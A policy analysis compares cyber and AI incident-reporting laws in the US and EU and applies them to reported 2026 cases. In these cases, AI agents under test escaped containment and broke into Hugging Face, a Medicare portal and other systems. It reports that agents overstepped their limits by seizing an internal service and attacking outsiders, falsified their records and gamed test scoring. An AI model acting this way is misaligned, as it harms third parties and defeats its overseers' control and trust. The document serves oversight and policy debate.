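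But the duty can't begin until CISA finishes the detailed rules, and it had already missed its legal deadline for doing so, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule there on 1 October 2026. The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, when Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that CISA had expanded its form for voluntary reports. Reporting under the law is still voluntary more than four years after Congress passed it.

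The rules are difficult partly because many companies already report to someone else. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) explains that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said that officials gave a lot of attention to fitting the new rules into the existing ones (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Legislators working on AI could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on one form before several agencies design their own.

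### What Europe's network rules found

The European Union has long required some companies to report network incidents. Under its current law, NIS2, organisations in important sectors must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

An older EU rule required telecoms companies to report incidents that seriously disrupted their service, whether the cause was an attack or a faulty software update. National authorities sent ENISA summaries of 168 significant incidents from 2021. System failures caused 59% of them, and malicious actions caused 8%. A rule that covered only attacks would have missed most of these incidents.

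This duty, like the US order on automated driving, applied regardless of who was at fault, an approach that would also suit AI agents. But disruption is a poor measure of spying or data theft, which can leave a service running normally. The Medicare break-in, for example, caused no reported interruption.

### Comparing the results

The regimes differ in what they bring out, how quickly and at what cost:

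| Regime | What it brings out | Speed | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State breach laws | Leaks of personal data | Varies by state | Letters, call centres and credit monitoring |
| 2015 sharing act | Technical signs of attacks | Real time, through CISA's service | About $1 million a month for that service |
| SEC rule | Attacks that companies judge material | Four business days after that judgement | Legal work, and possible help to attackers |
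| CIRCIA | Nothing yet under the mandate | 72 hours, or 24 for ransom payments, once in force | Preparation and overlapping reports |
| EU telecoms duty | Serious disruption, whatever the cause | Varied by country | Staff time at companies and national authorities |

The sharing service is the fastest of these regimes but reveals the least about companies' own failures. A machine can pass on an internet address in seconds, but someone has to investigate before a company can explain what went wrong. NIS2 and CIRCIA therefore call for early facts first and allow updates later. The evidence of reduced harm is strongest for the state laws, although it is mixed. None of these regimes has a reliable count of the incidents it misses.

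These rules also leave a gap for AI, because they mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that was attacked. If an AI agent stole personal data from an American company, state law would generally require the company, not the agent's developer, to warn the people affected. The company might not know whose agent it was, just as RubyGems and Hugging Face didn't. Only the developer's logs could show this, so a reporting law would have to put a duty on the developer too.

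## The first AI reporting laws and the proposals to change them

A few governments require AI developers themselves to report safety failures. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The 2026 intrusions were the first serious test of the EU and California laws, and it is unclear whether either required OpenAI to report even the break-in at Hugging Face.

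### Who must report, and how fast

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena point out that the laws define the term identically.

The EU AI Act contains two separate duties to report "serious incidents". Article 55 applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

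| Law | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
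| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State agency | Civil fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of yearly sales |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most severe or widespread cases | National market surveillance authority | Set by each country |

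OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets firmer deadlines for reporting under Article 55. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* lists them as five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Under Article 73, a company can send an incomplete report and finish it later, according to the guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*.

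Article 73 is not yet in force. The European Commission gave its start date as August 2026 in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales, the maximum penalty of 3% would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's limit for one violation.

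### Did California's law cover the Hugging Face break-in?

An event is a critical safety incident under the state laws if it fits any of four categories. Three of them require actual harm:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
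- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, and no one has suggested that it cost anything near $1 billion. It therefore fits none of these categories, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents.

The fourth category doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena applied these elements to the break-in in July, before OpenAI or outside investigators had published much about it.

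In July it wasn't clear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research later found that some agents had falsified their own records, which makes deception easier to argue. But the agents were mostly trying to trick the test's scoring system, which a court might not regard as one of OpenAI's controls.

Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably meets the condition that the incident happen outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. But the test was meant to produce hacking inside a sealed environment, not to see whether the agents would escape and attack a real company.

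The hardest condition to satisfy is that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that an event with little financial damage and no injuries is much less severe than the mass harm the law describes. But SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried out such an attack. The law doesn't explain how to measure an increase in risk.

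GovAI notes that California officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, thinks the threshold is too high. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Wiener thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, and sign a narrower one.

New York and Illinois will probably have the same problem, because a 72-hour deadline applies only to events that the law covers. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

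A company with doubts about each element has little legal reason to report. Suppose its lawyers think there is a 70% chance that an event involved deception, an 80% chance that it fell outside the purpose of the test and a 30% chance that it showed increased catastrophic risk. If these chances are independent, there is a 17% chance that the company had to report. Even if regulators were certain to learn of the event, the expected fine under California's limit would be at most about $170,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

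Arnold and Llerena also object that the law requires a report only once the company has information that governments want reports partly to obtain. A company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, until someone has investigated.

### Did EU law cover it?

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an AI system malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

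The EU's first criterion is death or serious harm to someone's health, which did not happen at Hugging Face. Another is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. That is much stricter than the test applied by the OECD's automated monitor, which classed the break-in as an incident because it compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure (OECD, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026). A website for sharing AI models may not count as critical infrastructure under the EU's wording.

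A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights would also qualify. If the agents had exposed personal data, that might count, since privacy is a fundamental right in the EU. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that the agents collected passwords and access keys for Hugging Face's internal systems, and that data protection law requires companies to report breaches even when no human attacked them. But the agents reportedly stole no customer data, and the company that held the data is generally the one that must report a breach.

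The remaining result is serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face had to pay to clean up its computer systems, but it isn't clear how much, or whether that cost counts as harm to property.

On a literal reading, the break-in doesn't clearly qualify. Fischer and Presta agree, and link to a *Lawfare* article in support. But that article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), argues that the break-in was reportable and warns that future incidents may not be. The European Commission's guidance also supports that view, because it counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding.

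Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model under test. The act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the break-in outside the reporting duty. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it had escaped.

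The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* replies that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. This is a good point, but it applies to only part of the event, because OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never released.

A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the act during testing, but that the act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This policy is sensible because developers often test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards, and exempting all testing would leave out the cases that most need attention. But the act doesn't state the rule in those terms, and a company that disagrees could challenge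 the Commission's interpretation in court.

The definition also fits poorly with the purpose of reporting. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that the reporting duty for high-risk systems should create an early warning system for harmful patterns. But a company doesn't have to report until serious harm has happened, so the required reports come too late to protect the first victim.

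### What OpenAI reported in Europe

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models. The company may have decided that reporting was safer. The Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

But OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems attack, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in mid-September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with OpenAI, but only after outside researchers had exposed it. OpenAI said it had been unable to confirm the researchers' claim that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the reporting duty narrowly.

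Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not filed a report on the German wiki, but The Next Web reports that the Commission says OpenAI has filed one. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI filed late. The Next Web points out that the agents stole nothing from the wiki and that nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is hard to say which deadline, if any, applied.

The AI Office didn't have to rely on these reports. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information from developers and fine them, and it has used the first of these powers several times:

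- **August.** It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies. One topic was whether developers ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.
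- **October.** News emerged that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not good enough.
- **November.** The Commission sent further questions to both companies. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.
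- **December.** Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The formal investigations might not depend on the reporting duty. Stanciuc writes that the Commission could treat the break-ins as failures to assess risk during internal research.

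This record largely supports the idea that a mandate with a high threshold leaves companies to decide whether to report. OpenAI judged for itself whether each event was serious enough. By mid-September, according to Euractiv, it had reported the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim had already made public, but not the RubyGems attack or the German wiki. The Commission would not have needed to ask how many incidents there had been if the reporting duty were effective. The act's independent scientific advisers have also raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report.

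The EU's mandate still achieved more than California's. The AI Office received a formal report on the worst known case, and it could demand better documents when it found the companies' inadequate. A high reporting threshold does less damage if the regulator can ask about events below it, although the regulator has to know enough about those events to ask.

### Federal steps in the United States

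No reporting law backs the White House task force's demand in October for immediate disclosure. The guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is voluntary too, but its definition of a control incident would work better than the states' definition of a critical safety incident. The guidance's definition depends on whether an agent broke its operator's limits without being told to, not on how much harm followed. A developer that followed the guidance would treat both the Hugging Face break-in and the agents' seizure of OpenAI's internal service on 5 July as incidents. The seizure falls well outside every state law, and a developer that did only what state law clearly requires might report neither event.

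The Federal Trade Commission has used existing consumer protection law to get information. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the agency demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Such demands can reveal more about incidents that are already public and sometimes uncover others, but only if the agency decides to investigate. The information also arrives months after any warning would have been useful.

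Congress could create a stronger system. In September, senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills reports that companies could face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If that penalty applied to late incident reports, the 29 days OpenAI waited before telling Australia about the Medicare break-in could have cost it up to $7.25 million. Unlike a fixed fine, a daily fine gives a company that has already missed the deadline a reason to report sooner.

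The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January. It may have a better chance if its sponsors reintroduce it in the next Congress. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. President Trump could still veto the bill.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

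GovAI wants future incidents like the Hugging Face break-in to be easier to identify and learn from. Each of its recommendations addresses something that went wrong in 2026:

| Recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | A regulator would have heard that agents had seized OpenAI's internal service |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Lawyers would have had less to argue about over the EU's research exemption |
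| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Investigators could have examined the staff decisions that OpenAI put off limits |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | RubyGems might have known in May whose agents were attacking it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators would have had more complete records |
| Pilot a safe harbour for candid, early reports | OpenAI might have told Australia sooner |
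| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Someone outside OpenAI could have questioned its decision to restart the tests |

The near-miss rule would have needed a short deadline to help Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders discovered the seizure on 5 July, and the break-in began on 11 July. Under California's 15-day limit, OpenAI could have waited until a week after the break-in ended to report the seizure. With a 72-hour limit, a regulator would have heard by 8 July. Any government office would have found it hard to read the report, understand it and contact OpenAI in the three days before the break-in began.

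The safe harbour looks less useful in the Medicare case, because OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before it reported, and immunity from penalties wouldn't have changed that. A rule requiring a short early notice would have made it report sooner.

Tracing agents is probably the most neglected of the seven. An agent could carry an identifier that websites can read, but an agent evading its developer's controls might remove it. Developers could instead keep searchable records of the outside addresses their agents contact, so they can answer quickly when a victim asks.

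None of the seven directly requires a developer to search for failures. A developer that never reviewed its old runs could keep all the required data and still have nothing to report.

### Other ways to redraw the duty

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, would replace the states' list of harms with a requirement that companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Companies would report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if no harm followed.

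The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify. But a law that only required companies to report whatever would surprise the government would leave them as much discretion as they have now. Arnold and Llerena therefore want an agency to have the power to write detailed rules and update them, adding new kinds of event as they appear and dropping kinds that everyone already understands.

They also want the reports to contain more information. State laws require little beyond the date and a short summary. A regulator wouldn't have learned from such a report how hard it was to escape from OpenAI's test environment, what instructions the agents had or whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI later published the warnings voluntarily, but not the instructions.

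Another problem is that some states restrict what their agencies can share about companies' internal use of AI. If Illinois received a report with serious implications for national security, the federal agencies best able to respond might never see it. The EU has planned for this better, because the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement.

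CSET's hybrid model would add a protected voluntary channel and a channel for the public. The public channel would have been useful in 2026 because outside researchers uncovered both the RubyGems and German wiki cases. The EU has moved in this direction. Mätzler notes that its AI Office has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The office can use these to learn about events that a developer prefers not to disclose.

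*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended starting with a narrow list of reportable harms and widening it as evidence accumulates. SB 53 started with a narrow list, but a very narrow list produces almost no reports to learn from. In 2026 the evidence for a wider list came instead from the press, researchers and the companies' own publications.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, follows up on the California report. It explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that legislators can make better decisions later. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and government can check their claims. SB 53's incident reporting has been disappointing as a source of evidence, because the public learned about the year's most informative failures by other means. Ziosi and colleagues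 say that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they discuss how it should sort the incident reports. Some of the people involved have moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives those reports since finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*.

Even with all these changes, the laws would not cover most companies that use AI. Matias and Zhang argue, with good reason, for extending incident reporting beyond frontier models. A hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants, or an agent that a small company builds on a rented model, can do harm even if its maker is not a frontier developer. Article 73 would cover some of these systems, but not before December 2027. Until then, the EU's reporting duty, like the states', falls mainly on the companies with the largest models.

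A simpler rule would require a report whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission. It would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, as well as those by Google's and Anthropic's models during tests. It would miss the seizure of OpenAI's own service and Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police. RubyGems would be a borderline case, because anyone may upload packages there but no one has permission to try to steal users' access keys. A law would therefore need at least one more trigger, and the federal definition of a control incident is a promising candidate.

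### Objections to stricter mandates

Companies worry, with reason, that a candid report will help people sue them. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The Commission says that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but that would not stop a plaintiff from using the facts in it.

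A law could keep the report out of court while letting plaintiffs obtain the underlying logs. This resembles the protection Danish pilots received and seems a fair compromise, but victims would be unable to use the developer's account in court, and it may be the best evidence they can get. They already have few legal options. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself.

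A lower threshold would bring in more reports of trivial events, and banks' suspicious activity reports show how serious that problem can become. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring immediate reports only for the most severe events and letting companies cover most others in regular summaries. That would reduce paperwork while still letting the regulator see patterns. They also suggest leaving the Hugging Face break-in to the summaries, which would be a mistake unless the victim still got an immediate warning.

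Developers might run fewer tests for dangerous abilities if those tests lead to embarrassing reports. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened because OpenAI was running such tests. This objection is stronger in the United States than in Europe, where the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks. California relies more on companies to design their own safety practices. A state that lowers its reporting threshold should therefore also set minimum requirements for testing and for searching logs.

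If a regulator collected near misses from every leading developer, a leak could reveal how to escape from their test environments. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules, and a regulator can also reduce the risk by asking for technical details only when it needs them. But secrecy can prevent useful outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face break-in because they could discuss it in public.

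**Weak agencies.** The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Critics in Europe have complained about the pace and funding of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If 30 companies each sent the unit one report a week, it would receive 1,560 a year, or fewer than one a week for each member of staff, so reading the reports need not be the main problem.

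Investigating them would be much harder. The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research studied only one incident and still could not examine everything. An agency of this size could do only a few such investigations a year alongside its other work, so it would have to choose them well or pay outside auditors to help. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers tell them, because even the most demanding rules rely on companies' own declarations.

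Reporting rules give large developers an advantage because they can absorb fixed costs, such as lawyers and staff on call, more easily than small ones. The state laws limit this problem by covering only frontier developers, and New York's applies only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The problem will matter more if the duty is extended to smaller companies. Legislators could ask those companies for a short notice when an outsider is affected, and leave the longer reports and independent investigations to developers that can afford them.
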